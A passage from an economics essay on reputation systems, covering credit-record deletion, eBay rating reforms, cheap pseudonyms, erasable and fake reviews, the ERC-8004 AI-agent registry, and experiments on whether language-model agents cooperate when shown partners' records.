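After deletion, people applied for loans at nearly twice the previous rate, and their access to credit grew substantially. Unlike Musto's former bankrupts, they still had better credit scores two years later, possibly in part because Swedish records covered much less serious lapses, including parking tickets and debts of as little as 100 kronor (about $13). In an earlier version of the study, fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of deletion.

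The evidence on whether defaults rose is mixed. In the pawnshop sample, people whose records had been kept for the shorter period were more likely to default again one to two years after deletion. By then the new rule covered both groups, so they faced the same penalty for a new default. Bos and Nakamura think people judged the penalty by their own experience rather than by the announced rule. Across the whole random sample, however, the share of people with a new default in any two-month period fell by 0.4 percentage points, from about 2.7%. That comparison has no control group, so other changes in the economy could explain the fall.

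Lenders also reacted soon after the government announced the change. They began to approve safer applicants on average, presumably because a clean file had become less reliable. The adjustment was small for most borrowers. In the second-riskiest fifth of approved applications, for example, the average estimated chance of default fell from 2.3% to 2.2%. Unsecured lending to households kept growing, but it had been growing before, so we can't attribute the increase to the shorter period. Bos and Nakamura conclude only that they cannot rule out a benefit.

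### When a whole country's defaults vanish at once

In 2012, a Chilean law forced credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, or 21% of the country's adults. Lenders could no longer tell most of these people from those who had never defaulted.

Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman estimated how the deletion changed the losses banks would expect from each borrower. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, those who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less, and total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Poorer people with short credit histories who had not defaulted lost the most, because banks could now confuse them with people who had. Zimmerman says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often hurt the kinds of people they aim to help. These estimates measure borrowing,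 so we can't infer from them whether the law made people default more.

In 2017 American credit bureaus carried out a smaller purge, removing public records other than bankruptcies from consumers' files. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. The side effect was similar to that of the larger purge. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted from parts of the market where such records had been common to parts where they had been rare.

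Deleting records of default also harms people who resemble the defaulters but have kept up their payments. A good record is most valuable to them, because lenders would otherwise consider them likely to default. Deleting one person's old default hardly affects them, but deleting millions at once makes everyone's clean file less informative.

### How long the law lets bureaus remember

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, credit bureaus may report bankruptcies for ten years and most other bad debts for seven. In practice, they drop Chapter 13 bankruptcies, in which people repay part of what they owe, after seven years. The limit applies to what bureaus report. As Musto notes, the law doesn't stop a bank from refusing someone because of an older default in its own records.

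European limits vary more. In 2014, according to Bos and Nakamura, Finland and Norway deleted defaults as soon as people repaid, while Sweden kept them for three years. British agencies keep most defaults for six years. EU data protection law sets no fixed limit, but it forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which had been keeping records of people's release from insolvency for three years. The court ruled that a private agency could not keep them longer than the public insolvency register, which deletes them after six months.

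In the United States, the main recent dispute has been over medical debt. The three large credit bureaus decided in 2022 and 2023 to drop medical debts that had been paid, were less than a year old or were under $500. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, issued a rule to remove the rest from the reports that lenders see. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule that July, finding that the agency had exceeded its powers. By then the agency's new leadership agreed. Several states have their own bans, but the agency said in October 2025 that federal law overrides them.

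The agency originally argued that medical bills poorly predict whether people will repay other loans. These bills often result from illness or a dispute with an insurer, so reporting them does little to deter misconduct. If the agency was right, deleting them would hurt lenders and other borrowers much less than deleting bankruptcies, which still predict repayment trouble after they disappear from the file.

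## Do online ratings keep sellers and buyers honest?

Online marketplaces depend on customers to volunteer their opinions, usually for nothing in return, whereas lenders routinely report payments to credit bureaus.

After a sale on eBay, a buyer can rate the seller as positive, neutral or negative and add a short comment. A bad rating harms the seller only if somebody acts on it. Other buyers may stay away or bid less, which is community enforcement. The platform may also push the seller's listings down its search results or close the account, which is closer to a fair-warden's ban than to a boycott by merchants. Large marketplaces now use both kinds of enforcement, so it is hard to tell which keeps a seller honest. eBay's early years are more informative because the site then imposed penalties only for fraud, according to *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues,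 2006).

### What is a good record worth?

One member of that team, the postcard dealer John Swanson, had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He assembled 200 pairs of similar postcard lots. He used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new identities with no history. He gave every buyer the same service. A listing mistake spoiled two pairs, leaving 198.

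Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his own name and 56% under the new ones. After allowing for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1% more for lots sold under the established name, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1% to 19%.

Some of the premium may also reflect bidders' trust from past dealings with Swanson rather than his public score. People who had left him feedback before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on his own lots and 11% of those on the new sellers' lots, counting each bidder once per lot.

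This premium gives Swanson a good reason not to cheat habitually, but much less reason to treat any particular buyer well. A seller who takes $15 and ships nothing gains at most $15, so losing the premium on 13 later lots would wipe out the gain. But one more negative rating among 2,000 positives would hardly reduce Swanson's premium.

A bad rating should hurt a newcomer more than an established seller. In eBay's records for one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no neutral or negative ones received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their sales. The figure was 2.5% for similar sellers with exactly one earlier neutral or negative rating.

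To see whether buyers used this information, the team bought lots from three of its own new identities and gave each identity one or two negative ratings. In 35 further pairs of lots, the sellers with negative ratings sold 14 and those without sold 16, and the negative ratings had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The sample is small, and buyers may have distrusted the negative ratings because they came from accounts with no ratings of their own.

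Resnick and colleagues favour the explanation that most buyers never saw the negative ratings. Each listing showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, and buyers had to click through to see more. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings beside the score. An early version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) found that the percentage of negatives affected prices only after that change. So buyers' power to punish sellers depended on what eBay chose to display.

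### After the first negative rating

The published version of that study followed the histories of individual eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Over four weeks, sales of 100 a week would rise to 122 at the first rate and fall to 72 at the second.

That is a much larger punishment than the postcard experiment found, but buyers may not be responsible for all of it. A seller who has lost interest in the business may both list fewer items and serve customers badly. Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left eBay, which fits this explanation.

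They also found that the second negative rating arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. A seller whose record is already spoiled has less to lose, like the marked traders whose incentives improve only as the mark nears its end. But buyers may also have become more willing to complain. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) uses eBay's internal data to show that when a seller with a good record gets a negative rating, later buyers become more likely to leave a rating themselves. The increase is larger among buyers whose own experience was bad. Part of the apparent decline in sellers' conduct may therefore come from buyers reporting more.

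### When every report is true

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, avoided this problem by having a computer record every seller's conduct truthfully. They recruited 144 students, who traded for 30 rounds and took turns as buyer and seller. In each round the buyer could keep 35 cents or send the money to the seller. The seller could then ship, which left each of them with 50 cents, or keep the money without shipping, which left the seller with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing.

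| | Strangers, no record | Strangers, full record | Fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often buyers bought | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| How often they bought from a seller with no history | 65% | 77% | 93% |

Strangers completed 2.8 times as many trades with the record as without it. Trade collapsed in the last two rounds, so most sellers had evidently been shipping to win future business. Fixed partners completed 1.8 times as many trades as strangers with a record, although buyers in both groups knew everything about their seller's past conduct and, in the standard theory, should therefore have traded equally often.

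Bolton and colleagues explain the gap by who benefits from each decision. A buyer who tried an unknown seller in the record group earned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents she could have kept. Her purchase gave later buyers useful information, but she got nothing for providing it. In a fixed partnership, a buyer could use that information herself, and trying an unknown partner earned her 40 cents on average.

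When a seller cheated, honest sellers lost some business too. Buyers matched with a seller who had shipped his last order bought 67% of the time if the previous seller they dealt with had been honest, but only 58% of the time if that seller had cheated them.

### Why people report, and why they are so kind

Buyers in a real marketplace also have to take the trouble to rate sellers. About half of eBay buyers did so in data that Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2002, even though a rating helps only other people. Resnick and colleagues compare a positive rating to saying thank you.

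A positive rating can be a request for one in return. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) describes sellers who wrote to buyers to say they had left a positive rating, or would do so once the buyer had. Some researchers have tried rewarding people for useful ratings. *Engineering cooperation*, also by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, lists examples of this work, including field experiments on eBay and case studies of Alibaba.

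The ratings people do leave are overwhelmingly positive. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that sellers received a negative rating only 1% of the time, and buyers 2%. Most deals probably went well, but Dellarocas and Wood estimated in 2008, partly from how often people left no rating, that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of eBay transactions. If the 1% and 21% figures are roughly right, only about one dissatisfied buyer in twenty left a negative rating.

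Underreporting matters more when the punishment is mild. In the earlier example with δ = 0.95 and g = 0.5, a permanent boycott could deter cheating even if the record caught less than 3% of it. If a bad mark instead lowers a seller's later earnings by only 8%, the record has to catch about a third of all cheating. For a busy seller whose next sale comes sooner, with δ = 0.99 from one sale to the next, catching 6% is enough. So a mild penalty and patchy reporting may still deter a large dealer from cheating, but they will do little to deter someone who sells only occasionally.

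Some raters withhold criticism because they don't want to hurt anyone. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online labour market where the average score rose strongly over the years, by more than better work could explain. They argue that raters feel guiltier about a bad score the more it harms the worker. As scores rise, a mediocre one stands out more and does more harm, so raters become even more generous. When the platform also asked employers for private feedback, the answers were more candid and predicted later performance better than the public scores did.

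### Fear of retaliation

Until 2008, an eBay seller could respond to a buyer's negative rating by rating the buyer negatively. This retaliation mattered to buyers because about 65% of traders had both bought and sold, and eBay combined ratings from both roles into a single score.

In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. If the buyer had already left a rating, the seller left one 87% of the time, compared with 51% if the buyer had not. When both sides left a bad or withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

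Buyers seem to have learned to be careful about when they complain. In more than 70% of the cases where only the buyer complained, the buyer waited until the seller had given them a positive rating. Other buyers presumably gave up on complaining.

A retaliatory rating also gave a trader leverage, because eBay let the two sides withdraw their ratings by agreement. The rule was supposed to encourage sellers to fix problems. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) tested this kind of rule in laboratory markets and found that it led traders to use ratings strategically and reduced both trust and honest dealing. eBay eventually dropped the option.

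### Which reforms changed how sellers behaved?

A platform can stop retaliation by hiding both ratings until each side has submitted one or the deadline has passed, or by letting only the buyer rate.

eBay chose the second approach, in two stages. In May 2007 it added anonymous ratings of one to five stars, which buyers could give to sellers alongside the ordinary ratings. In May 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving anything but positive ratings for buyers.

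Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels tested the first stage in the laboratory before eBay adopted it. They had 192 students trade in auctions where the seller chose the quality of the goods after the sale. Under the old two-way system, the students realised 47% of the possible value. The seller-only rating raised this by 27%. Hiding both ratings raised it by 16%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Buyers became tougher on middling quality under both reforms, but hiding the ratings made people less willing to leave them, and the share of sellers who left one fell from about 60% to 34%.

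Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied the second stage by following about 15,000 eBay users. The average star rating was flat before May 2008, then rose from 4.71 to 4.76, with most of the rise by October. Though small, this rise would have moved a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.09 stars and the others by 0.03. The number of sellers leaving the site did not increase.

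Klein and colleagues conclude that careless sellers started to behave better rather than leaving. The star ratings had always been anonymous, so less fear of retaliation among buyers can't easily explain the rise. If anything, unhappy buyers who had been too afraid to rate at all would now have lowered the average. In a sample of 470 negative comments from before the change, 43% mentioned poor communication and 12% mentioned slow shipping, which suggests that many sellers could improve with little effort. But 38% concerned goods that never arrived, which seems more serious than carelessness.

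The study has no comparison group, however, and eBay made other changes at the time. During 2008 it began using the star ratings in its search ranking and giving large sellers with high ratings a discount on their fees. Sellers may have been responding partly to these rewards and penalties.

The evidence on hiding ratings is more disappointing. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels collected figures from RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, and from MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian affiliate. Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz ran a large randomised experiment on Airbnb. The table sets these results beside those from eBay and the laboratory:

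| Change | Effect on ratings | Effect on conduct or trade |
|---|---|---|
| RentACoder hides ratings, 2005 | Correlation between the two sides' ratings falls from 0.62 to 0.21, and the average hardly moves | No data |
| MercadoLivre hides ratings for 21 days | 19% of buyers' ratings are neutral, negative or withdrawn, against 1.4% on eBay in the US | No data |
| Airbnb hides reviews until both sides have written one | More reviews, less retaliation and lower ratings | No reduction in adverse selection |
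| Laboratory market hides ratings | Fewer ratings, but tougher ones | 16% more value, not significant |
| Laboratory market adds anonymous seller ratings | Tougher ratings | 27% more value |
| eBay stops sellers rating buyers negatively, 2008 | More negative ratings at first | Anonymous scores rise by 0.06 stars, with no extra exits |

MercadoLivre differs from the American site in many ways besides its rating rules, so its figure proves little by itself. Together, though, these results suggest that hiding ratings made them more candid. Only the one-sided systems have reasonably good evidence that sellers behaved better, and the best field evidence for that comes from one reform on one site.

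One-sided ratings suit eBay because the buyer normally pays first and so has little opportunity to cheat. Sellers still told eBay about buyers who threatened them with bad ratings or asked their card company to reverse a payment after two months. A seller who can't rate buyers negatively has one less way to warn others about such buyers. Platforms like Airbnb can't simply copy eBay's solution, because a guest can wreck the host's home and hosts therefore need a record of guests as well.

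The rating scale can change the errors in ratings. In 2025 Tristan Botelho and co-authors reported on a home-services platform that replaced five stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Under the old scale, customers had rated non-white workers slightly lower than white workers. After the switch, that gap and the pay gap that went with it disappeared. A customer with a mild prejudice can take off one of five stars without calling the job bad, but with only two options he has to decide whether the job was good. However, the two-option scale doesn't separate excellent work from merely acceptable work.

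This reform changed workers' scores and incomes without requiring them to do anything differently. A change in scores may therefore matter a good deal to the people rated even when it doesn't affect how they behave.

### Buyers' punishments and the platform's

A platform has reasons to punish bad sellers that individual buyers don't have. In the experiment with truthful records, people cheated by one seller became warier of the rest. In 2015, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found something similar on eBay: a bad purchase made buyers less likely to return to the site. eBay loses their future business, and the seller responsible bears hardly any of that loss.

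Nosko and Tadelis also found a way to learn from buyers who leave no rating. They divided each seller's positive ratings by his total sales, instead of by the number of ratings he had received. Suppose two sellers have each made 100 sales without a negative rating, but one has 80 positive ratings and the other has 50. Their public records both show 100% positive. If unhappy buyers tend to stay silent, the second seller is probably worse.

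In an experiment, eBay moved sellers with a higher ratio up the search results shown to some randomly chosen buyers. Those buyers were more likely to come back and buy again. Sellers could not see the ratio, so they had no reason to change their conduct because of it. The benefit therefore came from steering buyers toward better sellers rather than from disciplining sellers. If eBay published the ratio, sellers would have a reason to give better service, but also to pester satisfied customers for ratings.

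It is unclear how much of the discipline on these sites comes from the community and how much from the platform. Buyers can punish sellers without the platform's help, since the postcard premium and the fall in sales after a first negative rating both predate eBay's use of ratings to rank search results. But one or two negative ratings did no measurable harm when the listing page left them out, and the best evidence of improved conduct comes from the year in which eBay also attached its own rewards and penalties to the scores. To separate the two effects, a platform would have to compare a market where it showed ratings to buyers but ignored them in search ranking with one where it hid ratings from buyers but used them in ranking.

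## What if a record can be escaped, erased or faked?

A bad rating on eBay attaches to an account, so a seller who ruins one account can open another with a new email address and look like a newcomer to buyers. Such an account is a cheap pseudonym, an identity that is easy to abandon and replace.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. The group expelled her, and she joined other groups, claiming new troubles. In another group, of about 400 parents of premature babies, a similar deception led members to check that everyone really was a parent. The suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

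### Why newcomers pay dues

A cheat can always come back as a newcomer, so a community that treats newcomers as well as everyone else can't punish anybody. Communities have to make being new unpleasant enough that people prefer to keep the names they have.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a share α of the players leave each period and newcomers replace them. The players meet at random in the prisoner's dilemma, with g and ℓ both equal to 1, and they discount the future only because they may leave. If they can't change names, they can all cooperate, including with newcomers. If they can change names, newcomers owe dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with probability q. Players in good standing cooperate in all other meetings.

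In a large population where mistakes are rare, an established player earns 1 + αq per period and a newcomer earns 1 − 2(1 − α)q. The gap between them is (2 − α)q. A player who cheats gains 1 now, but if she is still in the game next period, she loses this gap by starting again. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the players leave each period (α = 0.1), people stay for ten periods on average, and established players have to defect on newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer earns −0.05 in her first period and 1.06 in each later one, because she then gains by defecting on newcomers herself. Over her lifetime she can expect to earn 9.5 instead of 10, about 5% less. If a quarter of the players leave each period, the loss is 14%.

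Schemes for avoiding dues are fragile. If players threatened to defect forever after any cheating, one mistake would end all cooperation, as with contagion. They could charge dues only after a period in which somebody cheated, but in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every period, so they would still charge dues almost all the time. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than charging dues.

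Dues for newcomers are easy to find in practice. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but shipped to established buyers at once. When people traded Magic cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first.

### Fees and once-only identities

In the example with α = 0.1, an entry fee of about 1.1 would also stop players from cheating and coming back. It wastes nothing, because somebody receives the money. But people value money differently. If a unit of money matters only a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones, a fee that stops the rich from cheating and coming back has to be about 111. A lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 to a poor player, so that fee would keep the poor out. Newcomers could instead post a bond that they lose if they misbehave, but then some authority has to decide who misbehaved.

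Friedman and Resnick prefer an identity that each person can obtain only once in a given setting. An intermediary would issue it without learning which identity belongs to whom. They explain the cryptography with an envelope. Ann writes her new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has never asked before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet. Ann then takes out the sheet, which serves as her certificate. If she waits a while before using it, the intermediary can't assume that the next new pseudonym to appear is hers.

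Players would cooperate with certified newcomers and defect on anyone without a certificate, so honest newcomers would not be treated badly just for being new. Makridis (2026) makes a similar case in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* for newer tools, such as proof of personhood and credentials that the holder can't transfer. All these schemes need somebody who can tell when two applications come from the same person.

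### Deleting the bad entries

A trader who abandons an account loses its good entries too. He would do better to remove only the bad ones, as restaurants do when they bribe customers to take down Yelp reviews. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) works out what happens when everyone can remove their bad entries.

In his model, each action produces a signal, which the player chooses to disclose or erase. Partners see the disclosed signals but not how long the player has been active, how many encounters he has had or when each signal arose.

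Under these rules, cheating can't worsen someone's position, because he can erase the latest signal and leave his record as it was. His continuation value (what he can expect to earn from then on) may rise, but on average it never falls. Future partners can't punish him, so they can only motivate him with rewards. Each time he cooperates, his prospects must improve enough to make up for what he would have gained by cheating. But there is a limit to how good his prospects can get, and once he is close to it, he does best to cheat in every encounter and erase the evidence.

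Suppose g and ℓ are both 0.5, and players who expect to stay in the game value the next period 0.95 times as much as the current one. Pei's inequalities then limit each player to an average of about 76 acts of cooperation, however long they stay. Players who stay for 1,000 periods on average can cooperate at most 7.5% of the time, and the limit falls below 1% if they stay for 10,000. Longer lives make cooperation easier in most repeated games, but here they fill the population with old players who have nothing left to gain.

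Players with shorter lives can sustain some cooperation if g > ℓ, which means that a player gives up less by cooperating with a partner who defects than with one who cooperates. Economists then call the actions substitutes. Pei divides the population into juniors, whose records show no cooperation, and seniors, whose records show that they have cooperated at least once. Seniors defect on everybody. Juniors cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with each other, to become seniors.

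With g = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and an average stay of ten periods, about 11% of players are juniors and roughly one action in ten is cooperative. If the average stay were 100 periods, 99% of players would be seniors, and they would meet too few juniors for senior status to be worth earning, so the arrangement would fail. It also fails if stays are very short, because juniors are unlikely to remain long enough to benefit.

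If g ≤ ℓ and records show only a player's own conduct, Pei finds no cooperation in equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs. The players with the best prospects always defect, so someone must be willing to cooperate with a player who is certain to defect. But when g ≤ ℓ, anyone willing to do that is at least as willing to cooperate with everyone else, so a good record brings no advantage. This reverses the earlier results for first-order records, which supported strict cooperation only if g < ℓ.

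Real restaurants can't erase reviews so easily. Pei's results hold even if the owner has to pay a small bribe, but some angry customers will refuse any reasonable offer. Pei still identifies a simple remedy: platforms could show only ratings from, say, the last six months. Old good reviews would then disappear, and an owner who keeps erasing bad ones would run out of reviews to show. Showing the last 20 reviews would not help, because erasing a new review leaves the same 20 on display. Nosko and Tadelis's ratio of positive ratings to total sales would also help if buyers could see it, because a sale would still count in the total after its bad rating was erased.

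### Writing the good ones yourself

Pei thinks it is harder to invent good reviews than to remove bad ones, because most reviewers want to share an honest opinion and would rather stay silent than lie. But a seller with a language model can produce any number of plausible reviews and post them from new accounts, without needing customers to lie for him. When pseudonyms are easy to create, sellers can more easily fake a good record as well as escape a bad one. The main remaining obstacle is proof of purchase, on platforms that ask for it. A rival can post false complaints the same way.

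In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews took effect in October 2024. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices, including writing, buying or selling fake reviews, whether or not they are AI-generated, and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The rule also bans using groundless legal threats to remove criticism and selling bot-generated followers. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $53,088. At the maximum penalty, a fake review that earns a seller $100 is worth posting only if the chance of being penalized is below about 1 in 530.

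The chance may well be lower than that. The commission first acted publicly on the rule 14 months after it came into force, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. In May 2026 the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner, seeking civil penalties partly under the rule (Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*).

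A larger case followed in November, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle the commission's allegations and accepted a ban on suppressing negative reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein did not admit liability. The allegations also concerned delivery times and the origin of its cotton, so we can't tell how much of the payment was for the reviews.

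### A registry that anyone can write to

AI agents that trade with strangers also need records, and fines do little against reviewers nobody can identify. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for such records, went live in January 2026. It is designed for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. One registry gives each agent an identity, a second collects feedback from clients, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

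For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The third registry was not yet in use on any of those blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
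| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share citing a payment or a task | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The software stops an agent's owner from rating it, but checks only the account address, so the owner can rate the agent from a second account. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from the same source. That doesn't prove common control, because strangers might have funded their accounts from the same exchange. But accounts in the largest groups rated long lists of agents one after another, repeating the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than honest reviewing.

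A feedback score can be almost any number, and the registry's own summary is a simple average. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one false report with a score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if scores were capped at 100, a single perfect rating would lift the median agent's average above 90. Posting that rating on Base would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70 in payments.

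The standard's designers expected other services to filter the reviewers and did not intend the raw average to measure trust. Xiong and colleagues found that the systems needed to rate reviewers did not yet exist. They recommend using a median, requiring evidence of a real transaction and making feedback more expensive as the stakes rise.

Evidence of payment would help less than it seems, since an owner can pay his own agent from a second account and get a genuine receipt. The proposal to cap the influence of each person or organisation behind the accounts looks more promising. *AgentValve* (2026) similarly limits payments by how much trust honest agents extend to a group of accounts. If they extend $50 in total, adding a thousand fake accounts to the group does not raise the limit.

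### Who is the party behind an agent?

A merchant could change his name, but he couldn't become forty merchants. An agent's operator can run forty copies, retrain them, give them new instructions or sell them. So a record of an agent's conduct could attach to several different things:

| Record attaches to | What it is good for | How a cheat gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance (one running copy) | Establishing what happened in one encounter | Shut it down and start another |
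| Model (a particular trained version) | Predicting how other copies will behave | Retrain it or change its instructions |
| Operator (whoever runs and instructs it) | Deterring bad instructions and careless supervision | Open a new account |
| Owner (whoever keeps the profits) | Deterring cheating for profit | Sell the agent or set up a new company |

The earlier distinction between discipline and sorting helps choose between them. To predict conduct, a partner needs to know which model is running and what tools and instructions it has. A model's record should count for less after retraining, just as a seller's old ratings do when quality changes. But blaming the model for every offence would punish thousands of operators who use it honestly, while the operator who told it to cheat could switch to another model.

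To deter cheating, the record should attach to whoever decides how the agent behaves and profits from it, usually the operator or owner. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each earning 1 per period, with δ = 0.95. If partners boycott only the agent that cheated, the company loses 19. If it can replace that agent under a new name, it loses only the newcomer's dues. If partners boycott the whole company, it loses 1,900, so it has a strong reason to supervise all 100 agents. Medieval towns had a similar reason to supervise their merchants.

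In the ERC-8004 registries, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the identifier doesn't specify which model the agent is running. On Ethereum, the top 1% of accounts owned 58.5% of the registered agents, though some of these accounts belonged to platforms that registered agents for their customers.

Selling a name can do good as well as harm. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by Steven Tadelis. In one, skilled sellers pass their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative. In the other, the chance to sell a name gives its owner a reason to behave well until retirement. The blockchain records each sale, so a careful partner could discount feedback left before the latest sale.

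Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, propose a closed system instead. An authority gives each agent a certificate, the agent signs everything it reports, and regulators can restrict it or revoke its permissions. They acknowledge that a signature shows who submitted a report but not whether it is true. One operator could also obtain certificates for hundreds of agents unless the authority checked who was behind each application.

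It is probably best to keep a record for each verified operator, with separate entries for each model and version the operator uses. The record should show failures as a share of all dealings, because an operator with 100 agents will have about 100 times as many honest failures as an operator with one. But an operator can escape a bad record by cheaply setting up a new company. Unless the authority traces each company to the people who control it, new operators will have to pay dues like any other newcomer, for instance by leaving a deposit larger than what they could gain by cheating once and disappearing.

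## Do AI agents cooperate more when they can see each other's records?

Tying a record to the right operator helps only if other agents read it and treat cheaters differently. Two studies published in 2026 tested whether agents run by large language models do this. In one, seeing partners' histories raised cooperation only modestly, while in the other, public gossip took some models from never cooperating to almost always cooperating.

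### Six players and four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each player was told to maximise its own points.

One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma, with g and ℓ both equal to 1. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who can share the proceeds or keep them.

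In some runs, a model kept the same partner. In others, it met a new partner each round and was shown a record of that partner's last three rounds. In some of these, the record also included earlier rounds played by the partner's past partners. In all these runs, the models were told there was an 80% chance of another round.

Two other arrangements, mediators and contracts, did not rely on players' past actions. A mediator was a published rule that chose actions for any player who delegated to it. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegated and defect if only one did. A contract transferred points between players depending on their actions. In this prisoner's dilemma, if a defector has to give the partner 2 points, a player earns 1 point more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the partner does.

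The table puts average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates:

| | No mechanism | Partner's record | Richer record | Fixed partner | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
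| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With no mechanism to support cooperation, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Records increased cooperation, but fixed partners increased it much more, as they did among the students Bolton and colleagues studied. Records helped most in the trust game, the only one of the four games in which just one side can gain by cheating. According to the theory, community enforcement should work best in such games. Records didn't increase cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, where several models undercut their partners from the first round.

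Contracts and mediators worked best, but the experimenters' software enforced them automatically and without error. AI agents trading in an open market would need somebody to observe what each side did and collect the payments. Medieval courts struggled to do that when a merchant's agent was overseas.

### Did extra context do harm?

The richer record produced lower payoffs than the simpler one in all four games. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the additional information, or their way of presenting it, did more harm than good. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because most of the gap comes from the trust game, and the richer record did better in two of four further versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different record lengths or continuation probabilities.

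The simpler record may already have contained most of the useful context. Its entries in the prompts gave both players' moves, so it seems to have been a second-order record, which can show who cheated first. The richer record nested one agent's history inside another's, and the models may have had trouble reading it.

This prisoner's dilemma was also a hard case, because with g and ℓ both at 1, it narrowly fails Heller and Mohlin's conditions for cooperation, whether players see only the partner's past actions or those of both sides. The models also did not respond to the chance of future rounds as the theory predicts. When the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, cheats had more to lose, yet the payoff with the simpler record fell from 0.54 to 0.32.

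### Why trust a stranger more than a cooperator?

When partners changed every round, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one with no history. This seems to reverse the pattern in Friedman and Resnick's model, where newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they build a good record.

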